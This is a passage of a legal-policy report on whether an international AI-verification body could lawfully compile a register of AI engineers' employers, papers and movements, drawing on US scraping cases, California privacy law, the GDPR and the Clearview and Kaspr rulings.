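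Google had less success with its own suit over the same system. According to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, in California, dismissed its claims in July 2026 for two reasons. Many search results contain no copyrighted material, and the DMCA does not protect a barrier around those. Where the results did include copyrighted images, Google had not shown that the owners had authorised SearchGuard to protect them. A second dismissal followed on 9 November, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). The judge gave Google 21 days to amend its complaint again, Schwartz reports in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (2026).

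The two courts disagree less than their results suggest. The New York court distinguished Google's case because Reddit had described specific terms in its licence agreement that required Google to protect the content. LinkedIn could try to point to similar terms. Copyright does not cover bare facts such as an employer's name, a job title or a city. But a profile often also includes several sentences in which the engineer describes their work, and the New York court thought excerpts of that length could qualify for protection. The DMCA concerns how someone got to the page, so copying only the job title might not help a collector who used deception to get past a barrier.

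Google sought between $200 and $2,500 in damages for each act of circumvention. If a court counted each of the register's 5,000 profiles as a separate act, damages for a single round of collection would be between $1 million and $12.5 million, and a register meant to detect job changes would need many rounds.

### Fake accounts after hiQ

LinkedIn has focused its recent suits on companies that log in under false names. In October 2025 it sued ProAPIs, whose founder works from northern Pakistan, accusing it of running millions of fake accounts. ProAPIs allegedly charged up to $15,000 a month for the resulting data, according to The Record's *LinkedIn sues software company allegedly scraping data from millions of profiles*. Bloomberg Law's *LinkedIn Strikes Deal to Settle Scraping Battle With Startup* (2026) reports that the two sides told the court in February 2026 that they had agreed in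 principle to settle, with a judgment to follow. In July 2025 LinkedIn had announced that it had resolved a suit against another data seller, Proxycurl.

Wight told DIGIT that all of LinkedIn's suits against scrapers had ended in judgments prohibiting scraping. However, the parties agreed to several of those judgments. In *LinkedIn Corp. v. Mantheos Pte. Ltd.* (2022), for instance, the defendants accepted a final judgment while denying liability for LinkedIn's allegations, which included using hundreds of fake accounts and prepaid cards in false names. Such cases show that scrapers would rather settle than fight LinkedIn in court, but they do not change the law.

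It remains uncertain whether using a fake account also violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law. Farella Braun + Martel's *What Recent Rulings in 'hiQ v. LinkedIn' and Other Cases Say* (2022), a law firm's article on scraping, describes CFAA liability as possible. The firm represented hiQ, so it had no reason to exaggerate the danger. The article also cites *Sandvig v. Barr*, in which academics wanted to use invented profiles to test job websites for discrimination, as arguably supporting the opposite view. The court in that case warned that treating breaches of terms as crimes would let each website's owner write criminal law.

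A body compiling 5,000 files would be tempted to use fake LinkedIn accounts. Bloomberg Government's *LinkedIn Battles Online Scrapers in Perpetual Struggle Over Data* quotes LinkedIn's estimate that one fake account can sometimes scrape hundreds of profiles, so a few dozen might be enough to fill the register. But using them would expose the body to the one claim on which LinkedIn won outright against hiQ, and there are also ethical objections to investigators using false identities.

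### California's privacy law and data brokers

Many of the engineers on the register live in California, whose Consumer Privacy Act gives residents the right to see, correct and delete the personal information that businesses hold about them. Since 2023 these rights have also covered information that people provide as employees. But the act broadly exempts publicly available information, including anything a business reasonably believes was lawfully made available to the general public by the person or by widely distributed media. This exemption would normally cover an employer and job title on an open LinkedIn profile, but not details that an engineer shows only to chosen contacts. European law has no such general exemption, so it could still apply to an entry that the Californian act exempts.

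California law may treat inferences about a person differently from the facts behind them. In a 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general concluded that people may ask to see the inferences a business has drawn to build a profile of them, even if the inferences came from public sources. Keeper's prediction that an employee was about to leave and a note that an engineer has probably joined a secret project both look like such inferences. If a company kept the register, it might have to show the engineer the note but not the job titles that prompted it.

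The act applies to for-profit businesses that exceed certain thresholds, so it would not directly cover an intergovernmental verification body, but it could apply to the body's suppliers. California defines a data broker as a business that knowingly collects and sells the personal information of people with whom it has no direct relationship. Brokers must register with the state every year. Under the Delete Act of 2023, residents can use a state website to request deletion of their data from all brokers at once. Since August 2026, brokers have had to check for new requests at least every 45 days. A 2025 amendment requires brokers to disclose whether they have recently sold data to certain buyers, including the federal government and foreign actors.

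The exception for public information also limits these rules. A vendor that sells only open profiles may not count as a data broker, and a vendor that does count as one may refuse to delete public details. For the register, the deletion right matters most for the city and travel columns, which public profiles rarely fill completely. (The sale of phone-location data raises further problems.) Deletions would also make the records less reliable. An engineer who asks brokers to delete their data for ordinary reasons would disappear from a vendor's file at the next update, and a program that looks for sudden silences could wrongly flag this as a move to a secret project.

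### Filling the register

Reading profiles by hand is the safest way to fill the register, but also the slowest. At three minutes a profile, one analyst could read 5,000 public pages in 250 hours, or about six working weeks, and note each person's employer, role and city. If the analyst did not log in or get past any barrier, LinkedIn would have little basis for a CFAA or DMCA claim, and hardly any for a trespass claim. A contract claim would depend on whether the terms bound a visitor who had never accepted them. Monthly updates would need one or two full-time employees, which any serious verification body could afford. The body would not need scraping at this scale, though it might for a register of all 70,000 people who attend top AI conferences.

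An analyst who avoids logging in to LinkedIn will have incomplete data. Members can restrict their profiles to logged-in users or to their own contacts, and someone preparing to join a secret project could change the setting in a minute. Company pages and contributor lists outside LinkedIn would fill some of the gaps, but a determined engineer could still avoid being found. Logging in to look for restricted profiles would require the analyst to accept terms that forbid copying them.

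At the price that ProAPIs allegedly charged, buying a year's access to the data would cost up to $180,000, probably less than the analysts' salaries. The buyer would have made no agreement with LinkedIn and visited none of its pages, but it could still be liable if it directed the work. Loeb & Loeb report that the New York court let Reddit proceed against Perplexity as well as SerpApi because Perplexity had allegedly set the parameters and run the searches itself. In *hiQ*, the company's control over how its contractors logged in was enough to make it responsible for them. The register would require giving a vendor 5,000 names and asking for monthly updates, which would leave the buyer in a weaker position than if it bought a ready-made file.

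The body could also lose data it had purchased. hiQ had to delete its data and the software that produced them, and a vendor that lost a similar case might have to do the same during an investigation. The body would then have to explain to a suspected government why it could no longer show where its evidence came from. It could reduce this risk by asking vendors to document how they obtained each field, although a vendor that relied on fake accounts would have a strong reason to lie.

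A licence from LinkedIn would avoid most of these claims. The company already lets Google's search engine copy its pages, and others can apply for permission. Its Recruiter product alerts users when profiles change, which is one function the register would need. However, LinkedIn belongs to Microsoft, which develops AI models, and Microsoft's engineers would probably be on the register. A verification body that used the licence would depend on one of the companies it was checking, and that company could see which engineers the inspectors were looking up.

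Governments that signed an agreement could pass laws authorising the collection, and an international body might be immune from suit anyway. The engineers would have little protection either way. The platforms' lawsuits have kept some profiles out of commercial databases, but a platform can stop objecting whenever it is paid or told to, and California's statute mostly doesn't cover public profiles. For staff who live in the United States, the legal obstacles to filling in the register's first few columns are therefore mainly rights held by the platforms rather than by the staff.

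## European data protection law applied to a register of staff

Engineers in Europe have rights against anyone who compiles profiles of them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since May 2018, covers almost anything an organisation can do with personal data, including copying, sorting and storing it. Most of the duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. If a company or research institute were the controller of the staff register, it would need a legal ground for keeping the register, would normally have to tell the engineers about it, and would have to deal with their requests and objections. An intergovernmental verification body may fall outside the regulation.

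The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU, and the two texts are still similar. The British version matters for this register because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

### Public profiles and foreign collectors

In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, under an earlier directive, that data protection law still covers personal information that has been published. The case concerned a Finnish company that sold people's tax details by text message after the details had appeared in print. The judges reasoned that exempting everything published would deprive the law of most of its effect. In 2017 the same court held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data. By the same logic, an analyst's note that an engineer has probably joined a secret project would be the engineer's personal data.

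A controller with an office in the EU must apply the regulation to all the data it handles in connection with that office. An institute in Brussels would therefore owe duties to all 5,000 people on the register, including those in Shanghai and San Francisco. Under Article 3, a controller without an office in the EU is covered if it offers goods or services to people there, or if its work relates to monitoring their behaviour there. An institute in Washington would probably owe duties only to the engineers who were in the EU, whatever their citizenship, so the regulation would generally not protect a French engineer working in California.

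The British litigation over Clearview AI contains the most detailed discussion of what counts as monitoring. Clearview, an American company, scrapes photographs of faces from the public internet. Its customers, mostly police forces and security agencies, upload a picture of someone and receive similar pictures with links to the pages they came from. In May 2022 the UK Information Commissioner fined the company £7,552,800. Clearview had no office in Britain, and its only British customers had been a few that tried the service in 2019 and 2020. It argued that any monitoring was done by its customers, and that a British regulator had no right to interfere with the police work of foreign states.

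A lower tribunal accepted Clearview's argument about foreign states in 2023. The Upper Tribunal overturned that decision in October 2025, in *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025). It held that the exclusion Clearview relied on concerns activities that EU member states have kept under their own control, and does not protect a private company that sells services to foreign police.

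The judges also interpreted monitoring broadly. They agreed with the Commissioner's lawyer that a hotel monitors people when it records them with a lobby camera, even if nobody watches the recording. Automated collection and sorting counts as monitoring if someone may later use the data to profile people. Clearview objected that it sorted its images by face rather than by behaviour. The Upper Tribunal replied that anyone who wants to monitor people's behaviour would organise the data by person. It added that the regulation covers a company whose work is closely connected with someone else's monitoring. A vendor that compiled the staff register could therefore be covered even if only its client looked for signs of secret projects.

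The register is easier to classify as monitoring than Clearview's database. It would deliberately record employers, cities and trips and keep them up to date, whereas Clearview's pictures reveal where people work or travel only by accident, and by the company's own estimate only about 2% of them came with location data. An earlier English judgment suggested that merely collecting information about a person's behaviour "might not" be monitoring, so a list of names and employers compiled once and never updated might fall outside the rule, though it could not show who had left.

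The ruling may still be overturned. *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (ICO, 2025) reports that Clearview received permission to appeal in December 2025. The Court of Appeal scheduled the hearing for 19 to 21 October 2026, according to *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026), but it appears not to have given judgment by early December 2026. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that the company still denies monitoring behaviour and warns that an order to delete data could end its business. Before the Upper Tribunal, its barrister conceded that Clearview would be in "grave difficulty" if the words were read in their ordinary sense, but argued that courts should read laws that apply abroad as narrowly as possible. The judges saw no reason to read this law that way, because the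 legislators had plainly intended it to apply abroad.

EU courts don't have to follow British rulings, but EU regulators had already reached similar conclusions. The Italian, Greek and French authorities each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Enforcing these decisions is harder. In 2023 the French regulator added a €5.2 million penalty because Clearview had not complied with its order. An institute with no staff or assets in Europe might likewise ignore a fine, although its European partners and data suppliers could not ignore one as easily.

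### Finding a legal ground

Under the GDPR, a controller needs at least one of six grounds to use personal data. Consent is one of them, but it must be informed, freely given, and as easy to withdraw as to give. Someone about to join a secret project would refuse consent or withdraw it. AI companies could make consent a condition of employment, but it would then hardly be freely given.

A second ground covers tasks in the public interest that are set out in EU or national law. An institute cannot use it merely because it believes its work serves the public. Governments that joined an agreement on AI could pass a law that sets out the task and assigns it to an agency or even a private institute. They could also require AI companies to report staff changes, which would give the companies a legal ground for sharing the data.

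Without such a law, the controller would have to rely on legitimate interests. This ground allows the use of personal data without consent if the controller has a legitimate interest, the data is necessary for that interest, and the rights and interests of the people concerned do not override it. Public authorities cannot use this ground for their official tasks.

### The legitimate-interests test

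A legitimate interest must be lawful, clearly defined and real when the data is collected. In 2026 it is hard to claim an interest in detecting undeclared training runs, because no agreement requires anyone to declare training runs. A research institute could more plausibly claim an interest in studying where AI specialists work, as Zegart and Johnston did for the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers. The institute would then have to use the data only for that purpose or a compatible one, and passing names to inspectors as suspects would be a different use.

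A company would also have difficulty justifying the collection as a way to help governments. In a 2023 judgment about Meta's use of Facebook data, the Court of Justice held that a private business cannot, in principle, rely on an interest in helping the authorities detect crime when this is unrelated to its own commercial activity. The judgment suggests that private companies should not take on police functions without a law that requires them to, although a vendor could argue that selling such information is its commercial activity.

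The necessity step would be even harder to satisfy. The controller must show that it could not reasonably achieve its aim as effectively by less intrusive means. Staff records would wrongly flag many innocent people, and electricity use and chip purchases might reveal a hidden project without any personal data, so the controller would have to explain why it needed the records. It could answer that a small research project leaves few physical traces. This argument supports some collection, but the controller would have to justify each column in the register separately.

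The last step weighs the controller's interest against the effects on the engineers and considers whether they could reasonably expect this use of their data. People who put their careers on LinkedIn expect recruiters and former colleagues to read them, but few would expect an analyst to compare each update with their travel and publications to work out whether they were taking part in a secret project. The severity of the possible consequences also counts, and an interview with officials of a rival government is far more serious than an unwanted job offer.

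How the data were collected can also affect the balance. Many website owners use a file called robots.txt to ask automated programs to stay away from some or all of their pages. Clearview's own general-purpose scraper followed instructions in these files that excluded search engines, but the Upper Tribunal records that its outside contractors' scrapers did not. In guidance for AI developers issued in June 2025, the French regulator advised excluding websites whose owners use these files or CAPTCHAs to object to scraping. A controller that bought data from contractors would have to find out whether they had excluded those websites.

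The test lets a controller count the importance of its aim, including benefits to the public, and supporters of the register would point out that the danger they want to prevent is enormous. But their argument depends on how much the register would reduce that danger, which may be very little if governments can staff secret projects with people who are not on it. Safeguards such as early deletion and human review of every flag would help the controller's case.

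No court or regulator has applied the test to a register like this one. The likely results differ a good deal between columns:

| Data | Is it necessary? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Employer and role | Probably, since the register could not detect departures without them | Could pass if the information is open to everyone and the controller informs people |
| Papers | Partly, since counts of papers by topic may do as well | Could pass for professional work, with limits on what the controller infers |
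| City | Doubtful, since people move for many reasons | Uncertain |
| Travel | Weak evidence of secret work | Would probably fail without a specific law |
| Notes on suspected secret work | Needed only after other evidence has pointed to a project | Would probably fail as a routine entry |

### Nationality, photographs and political posts

Unless an exception applies, Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits using data that reveals racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade-union membership, as well as data on health or sex life and biometric data used to identify someone. Even when an exception applies, the controller also needs one of the ordinary legal grounds.

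Nationality is not on the list of sensitive categories, so a column recording that an engineer holds a Chinese passport would not automatically break the rule. But if an analyst guessed the origins of American citizens from their surnames and birthplaces, the result would be data about ethnic origin. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that the stricter rules also cover information from which someone can infer a sensitive fact. The case concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption website, where publishing the name of an official's partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation.

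A photograph of an engineer becomes biometric data only when software measures the face to identify the person, for example to match a conference photograph with a profile that uses another name. The UK Commissioner found that Clearview had breached Article 9, among other provisions. A register without photographs would avoid this problem and lose little, since the other columns already identify people.

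The GDPR has an exception for sensitive information that people have manifestly made public themselves. An engineer's open post about politics or a union campaign at an AI company may qualify, but a colleague's photograph of the engineer at a union meeting would not. A program that copied whole profiles would collect both, so a controller should copy only fields chosen in advance.

Sensitive data may also enter the register when an analyst tries to clear someone suspected of secret work. If an engineer's repeated trips were visits to a sick parent, the analyst would have to learn about the parent's health to dismiss the suspicion, and a record of the reason would be health data. Parental leave, medical treatment and religious retreats can raise the same suspicion. A controller that investigated its false alarms more carefully would therefore learn more about people's private lives.

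### Kaspr

A French case about LinkedIn profiles comes closest to the staff register. Kaspr sold a Chrome extension that gave customers the professional contact details of people whose LinkedIn profiles they visited. It collected these details from LinkedIn and other sources, such as the registries of website owners, into a database of about 160 million contacts. Customers used the details for sales, recruitment and identity checks. People who received unwanted approaches complained to France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, which describes the case in *Data scraping* (2024).

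LinkedIn users could keep their contact details private or show them to their direct connections, to their connections' connections as well, or to everyone on LinkedIn. Kaspr had collected details that users showed only to their connections or to their connections' connections. The CNIL decided that this went beyond what people could reasonably expect when they joined a professional network. Users who let these people see an email address had not authorised a company to put it in a commercial database, so Kaspr had no legal ground for collecting these details.

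Kaspr also kept data for too long. It stored contact details for five years, but restarted the period whenever it updated a profile, generally because the person had changed job or employer. Someone who changed jobs every four years would have stayed in the database for their whole career. A staff register could easily have the same problem, because its purpose is to record job changes, and each would count as an update. A controller could instead start the period on the day it first collected an entry, or keep records of former employers only as long as it needed them to spot unusual departures.

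For four years, Kaspr did not tell people that it had their data. In 2022 it began sending them an email in English with a link for objecting. The CNIL found this email neither transparent nor comprehensible enough. AI researchers are more likely to read English than most of Kaspr's 160 million contacts, but a careful controller would also write in French to an engineer in Paris.

When people asked where Kaspr had found their details, it replied only that they came from publicly accessible sources. The company may have been unable to trace each item, but it knew some of its sources and listed them in its privacy policy. The CNIL held that Kaspr should have told people what it knew. For the staff register, this would mean recording the source of each field from the start, including the names of any vendors.

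In December 2024 the CNIL fined Kaspr €240,000. The EDPB, the board of the EU's national data protection regulators, lists France as the lead authority in the case and all the others as concerned, so the decision matters outside France too. The fine was small, about 0.15 cents per contact, and the orders that came with it were more important. Kaspr had six months to stop collecting restricted details and delete those it had, stop renewing the storage period automatically, inform people in a language they understood, and answer their requests properly. If it could not tell which details had been restricted, it could instead write to everyone affected within three months about their right to object, and use the data for nothing else.

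Kaspr did more than the CNIL's order required. In March 2026 the CNIL reported in *Closure of the order issued against KASPR* (2026) that the company had deleted its whole database and stopped collecting anything from LinkedIn. Kaspr also provided its notice in all the official languages of the EU and answered the people who had complained. The CNIL closed the order without collecting the threatened penalty of €10,000 per day of delay.

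The CNIL treated contact details that people had left visible to everyone as lawfully collected, so its decision didn't forbid all scraping of LinkedIn. For those details, it criticised only how long Kaspr kept them and how it dealt with the people concerned. It didn't base any of the breaches it found on LinkedIn's own ban on scraping. In the United States, by contrast, the main risks come from breaking LinkedIn's terms and getting past its barriers. A controller that copied only open profiles and informed everyone whose profile it copied would have a reasonable defence in France, though LinkedIn could still sue it for breach of contract.

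That defence would be weaker for the register than it was for Kaspr's open contact details. Kaspr's customers wanted to contact people about jobs and products, which is a common reason for having a LinkedIn profile. They weren't trying to find out what someone was hiding. Mondaq's *Commercial prospecting in France* describes an earlier French case, a €20,000 fine for Nestor, which had scraped LinkedIn to list prospective customers. That case is even less similar because one of Nestor's main breaches was sending them advertising without their consent, and the register would not be used for advertising.

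### Telling people that they are on the register

Article 14 of the GDPR applies when a controller gets personal data from a source other than the person they describe. The controller must tell that person its identity, what data it holds and where it got them, its purpose and legal ground, who will receive the data, how long it will keep them, and what rights the person has. It must do so within a month, or sooner if it contacts the person or passes the data to someone else first.

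A controller need not notify people if they already have the information the notice would contain, or if a law expressly provides for the collection and protects their interests. It may also be exempt if notifying them is impossible, would take disproportionate effort, or would seriously impair the purpose of the collection. In those cases it must still protect their interests in other ways, for example by publishing the notice.

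The Polish authority considered what counts as disproportionate effort in 2019, when it fined the business-information company Bisnode about 943,000 złoty (€220,000). Bisnode had copied details of people who ran their own businesses from public registers. It emailed those whose email addresses it had, but for about six million others it only put a notice on its website, because it considered writing to them too expensive. The authority said Bisnode had their postal addresses or phone numbers and could have used them. In December 2019 a court in Warsaw upheld the duty to notify people still in business. It set aside the fine, which the authority had to reconsider, and the part of the decision about people whose businesses had closed.

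After *Bisnode*, cost would be a poor excuse for not notifying the people on the staff register. Sending 5,000 emails costs almost nothing, and many papers print their authors' email addresses. People who publish nothing would be harder to contact, but a letter to their employer's office would reach most of them.

The controller's better argument would be that giving notice defeats the register's purpose. A government planning a secret project could find out which of its engineers had received a letter and recruit the others. Engineers who knew about the register could restrict their profiles or list a false employer. However, any state that had signed an agreement on AI would already know that inspectors monitored researchers, and could guess most of the names from published contributor lists. Notice might also discourage some people from joining a secret project.

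The exception applies only as far as secrecy is necessary, so the controller would have to distinguish between routine entries and active investigations. It could tell everyone that it recorded their employer and role without revealing which patterns it considered suspicious. If an inquiry into a particular organisation began, the controller could have a stronger case for delaying further notices until they would no longer endanger the inquiry. A register kept secret from all 5,000 people for years would be much harder to defend. EU countries can pass laws that restrict the right to notice and other rights to protect national security or prevent crime, but a private institute cannot impose such restrictions itself.

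### Access, correction and objection

Anyone on the register could ask for a copy of their entry, including any notes about them. They could then spot mistakes, such as an entry that merges the careers of two people with the same name. The GDPR requires controllers to take reasonable steps to keep data accurate, and the person could demand a correction. But a member of a secret project could also learn from a request that inspectors had noticed them. A controller may withhold information to protect other people's rights, for example by concealing a whistleblower's identity, but it would usually need a specific law to withhold its suspicions about the person making the request.

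People can also object when a controller uses their data on the basis of legitimate interests or a public task. The controller must then stop unless it shows compelling grounds that override their rights, and it generally has to suspend use while it decides. According to the Polish authority, more than 12,000 of the roughly 90,000 people Bisnode notified objected, or 13%. At the same rate, about 670 people on the staff register would object. The actual number could be far higher, because a file that may lead to an interview is more worrying than a business directory.

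Each objection would leave a gap in the register or require a reasoned refusal. Members of secret projects could remove themselves if the controller deleted entries on request, but the right would mean little if it refused everyone on the ground that its purpose was vital. The controller might also be tempted to treat an objection as another indicator of secret work, which would penalise people for using a legal right and would probably flag mostly people who just dislike being monitored.

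Using software to flag people on the register could also fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. In a 2023 case about Schufa, a German credit-rating agency, the Court of Justice held that a score can itself be such a decision if a bank relies heavily on it. If inspectors interviewed everyone to whom the register's software gave a high score, the scoring might break the rule even though humans conducted the interviews. To avoid this, an analyst would need to examine the evidence independently and have real authority to reject a flag.

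Before starting, the controller would almost certainly have to carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis that the GDPR requires for uses of data likely to put people at high risk. The assessment describes the planned use, examines whether that use is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and the measures against them. The UK Commissioner faulted Clearview for not doing one. For the staff register, a serious assessment would have to estimate how many innocent people the software would flag, and no proposal for monitoring researchers includes such an estimate. If the risk remained high despite the planned safeguards, the controller would have to consult its regulator before collecting any data.

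### The Digital Omnibus and the UK's 2025 Act

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. One change would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information would not always count as personal just because someone could use it to identify an individual. This might have helped a controller that gave an outside analyst a copy of the register with codes instead of names. In October 2026, however, the member states agreed on a negotiating position that keeps the current definition, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. A register with names would have been personal data under either definition.

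The member states' position would simplify how organisations handle "unfounded or excessive" requests and the duty to inform people in some "low risk" situations, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). A controller could hardly describe a search for members of secret projects as low risk. An institute that studied the AI workforce might benefit more from a new definition of scientific research, which comes with exemptions.

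The position would also confirm that companies may train AI models on personal data under legitimate interests, subject to a right to object, as Rudl (2026) explains in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. That would help the engineers' employers more than anyone trying to monitor the engineers. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. Negotiations can begin only after the European Parliament agrees its own position, which it expects to do in February 2027, so the existing rules will apply for some time.

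The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a June draft that the October position replaced, contains a useful precedent for a verification agreement. It dealt with tax agreements under which governments regularly send personal data to other countries or international organisations. Several member states wanted the GDPR to make clear that it allows these transfers, so the draft added an explanatory passage and a small amendment, with governments expected to provide appropriate safeguards. If governments wanted this reassurance for tax records, they would probably want it for files on AI researchers too.

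Britain moved further from the EU's rules with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which created a list of "recognised legitimate interests", including national security, defence and the prevention of crime. The relevant provisions took effect in February 2026. A private controller that uses personal data for a listed purpose must still show that it needs the data, but it no longer has to weigh its interest against the rights of the people concerned. If an institute could convince the regulator that finding secret AI projects protects national security, it would not have to apply this balancing test to Google DeepMind's engineers in London, but would still have to apply it to those in Paris.

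## Publications, code and the linking of scattered records

The column listing papers is the easiest part of the staff register to defend. Researchers put their names on papers so that others can credit, cite and hire them, and several organisations compile those names into databases for anyone to reuse. Code-sharing sites set stricter terms, and an analyst who links a person's papers to their other traces online needs a much stronger justification.

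### Reuse terms

Many AI papers appear first on arXiv, a free online archive. Authors who submit a paper agree that their names, and any affiliations they give, will stay online permanently. arXiv releases these details under CC0, a standard copyright waiver, and its *Policy for metadata harvesting* allows commercial and non-commercial reuse.

OpenAlex, the catalogue that Zegart and Johnston used to study DeepSeek's authors, offers its complete dataset of more than 477 million works under the same waiver. It uses software to group works into author profiles and does not ask the authors first. According to OpenAlex's *Author profile privacy*, the organisation corrects mistakes for free but deletes a profile only if someone's circumstances, such as a verified safety risk, outweigh the value of a complete public record. An engineer who simply disliked being on an inspector's list would probably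 not qualify. Even when OpenAlex deletes a profile, the name stays on the papers.

ORCID, the numbering service for researchers, gives them more control by letting them choose which fields of their record are public. It publishes all the public fields in one file each year. ORCID's *Public Data File Use Policy* sets no conditions on using the file, but notes that ORCID can waive only its own rights, so researchers keep their rights of privacy and publicity. The live registry is covered by a contract, ORCID's *Terms and Conditions of Use*, which permits commercial reuse of public fields but forbids using the registry to harass or stalk people or to violate their privacy rights. A verification body could avoid the contract by downloading the annual file, but that file may be a year out of date. Engineers who later made their records private could not withdraw copies already downloaded.

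GitHub, a Microsoft site where programmers store and share code, is much stricter. Its *Acceptable Use Policies* let researchers use public information only if it is non-personal and any resulting publications are open access. Anyone who collects personal information may use it only for the purpose that the user authorised, and few programmers have authorised anyone to check whether they have joined a secret project. Collectors must also respond promptly to removal requests. These rules apply whether they scraped the data or used GitHub's official interface.

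A copyright waiver doesn't replace a legal ground under the GDPR. Rankless, a tool for exploring scholarly output, takes its records from OpenAlex and is subject to the courts of Budapest. Its *Data Processing Notice* treats authors' names, affiliations and works as personal data and gives legitimate interests as the legal ground for processing them.

The British government already uses OpenAlex's author records for purposes that include national security. The Government Office for Science's *Privacy notice related to academic research data received by GO-Science* (2025) lists four aims, including identifying influential researchers and understanding security risks in research. The legal basis is a public task. Other agencies receive the data in anonymous, aggregated form, although the government may share personal data with third parties when this is in the public interest. After three years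 it reviews whether it still needs the data. This is the closest existing equivalent of the papers column, and it required no treaty, but none of its four aims is to find out whether a particular author has broken a rule.

### Exemptions for research and journalism

The GDPR relaxes several duties for scientific research. A controller may reuse data collected for another purpose and keep it longer. It may also refuse to delete data, or omit individual notices, where complying would seriously impair the research. In return, Article 89 requires safeguards, including the use of anonymous or coded data wherever the research can be done with it.

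The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), a draft from April, lists six signs of genuine research:

- a systematic method
- adherence to the field's ethical standards
- results that others can check and criticise
- independent, qualified researchers
- the aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing
- the potential to contribute something new to science

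Work that has all six is presumed to be research. If some are missing, the controller must show why the work still qualifies. In the draft's example, a retailer that analyses customers' purchases for its own marketing and shares the results with nobody does not qualify.

Zegart and Johnston's study would have a good claim to the exemption, since they published their method and reported mostly totals. A verification body could work just as systematically, but it would answer questions set by governments, report to them in confidence, and aim to decide whether someone had complied with an agreement. Research ethics is meant to protect participants from harm, whereas a finding of non-compliance is supposed to have consequences for the employer and perhaps the engineer. Except in approved medical research, British law explicitly excludes work done to take measures or decisions about a particular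 person from the exemptions.

Commissioning a university to compile the register would not solve the problem, because passing the names to inspectors would still be a different use. The EDPB presumes that moving data into research is compatible with its original purpose, but that presumption does not cover moving data from research into enforcement.

Journalism has its own exemption in Article 85, which requires EU countries to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, including journalism and academic writing, but leaves the details to national law. In the 2008 case about Finnish tax records, the Court of Justice defined journalism broadly, as disclosing information, opinions or ideas to the public, and did not limit it to media companies. The Finnish authorities nevertheless banned the mass publication of the records. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban in 2017,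 partly because it doubted that publishing raw data on 1.2 million people contributed to public debate.

A newspaper investigating a secret training project could therefore probably keep files on the engineers involved, and a nonprofit that published its findings might be able to as well. A verification body that reported only to governments would disclose nothing to the public. Publishing the whole register would be very unlikely to make it qualify, because that would expose 5,000 people and resemble the Finnish company's mass publication.

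### Joining four traces

Record linkage means deciding that entries in different sources describe the same person. Take a fictional engineer, Wei Zhang, who worked for an American AI company and has left four traces online:

| Trace | What it shows by itself |
|---|---|
| Author entry on a 2025 paper | Wei Zhang worked at the company on training across several data centres |
| Code account "wz-ring" | Someone improves networking software, and the time stamps change in March from California's time zone to Kazakhstan's |
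| Photograph of a conference badge | A Wei Zhang now works for a mining company |
| Post by the forum user "slowgradient" | Someone who has moved abroad is fixing a fault that appears only above 10,000 chips |

The code account uses an email address printed on the paper. The photograph shows the badge's wearer beside one of the paper's other authors. The forum post links to a correction that "wz-ring" had made an hour earlier. Together, these sources suggest that a specialist in large training runs has moved to Central Asia, officially works for a mining company and has access to more than 10,000 chips. An inspector could not have learned this from any one of them, and would have good reason to ask the mining company about it.

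The joined record also contains information that the analyst didn't need. In older posts, "slowgradient" discusses a divorce, treatment for depression and the government's policies. Once the account is linked to Zhang, these posts become data about the health and political opinions of a known person. The GDPR's exception for sensitive facts that people have manifestly made public would be a weak defence, because Zhang used a pseudonym to avoid being recognised.

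Each join is also a guess. If each of the three is 90% likely to be right, and the errors are independent, the whole chain is only about 73% likely to be right.

### Records of different people

The badge in the photograph might belong to another person named Zhang Wei. Different Chinese names can become identical in Latin letters. For example, 张伟, 张薇 and 章巍 are all written Zhang Wei. A 2007 count of identity records found about 290,000 people in China called 张伟 alone. Matching on name and field would not reliably tell them apart, since many work in engineering.

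OpenAlex acknowledges that its software sometimes gives an author a namesake's paper, splits one person's work between two profiles or shows an old affiliation as current. A namesake's paper can add a false career change to an author's record, as the odd affiliations in the DeepSeek study suggest. A split profile can make an author seem to have stopped publishing, because new papers go to the second profile. If 2% of the 5,000 entries showed a false career change or a false halt in publishing, 100 people would look suspicious because of clerical errors.

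False merges are more common for names that many people share when written in Latin letters, so the register would probably flag engineers with Chinese names more often, including American citizens who had never worked in China. The Chinese government could fairly call this discrimination, even if nobody intended it.

ORCID created its numbers to distinguish people who share a name, and a matching number is far stronger evidence than a matching name. But engineers don't have to register, and those who do don't have to keep their listed employer up to date. Corrections also spread slowly. OpenAlex usually fixes a profile within days, but a verification body that had downloaded the data earlier would still have the error. It would need to update its copy regularly without overwriting its own analysts' corrections.

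### Identifying people from what they write

Until recently, connecting a pseudonymous account to a person took a skilled investigator hours. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models could do it cheaply. The study used 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A language model removed names, links and usernames from a summary of each person's posts, and an AI agent then searched the web for the author. The agent correctly named 226 users (67%), wrongly named 25 and gave no name for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

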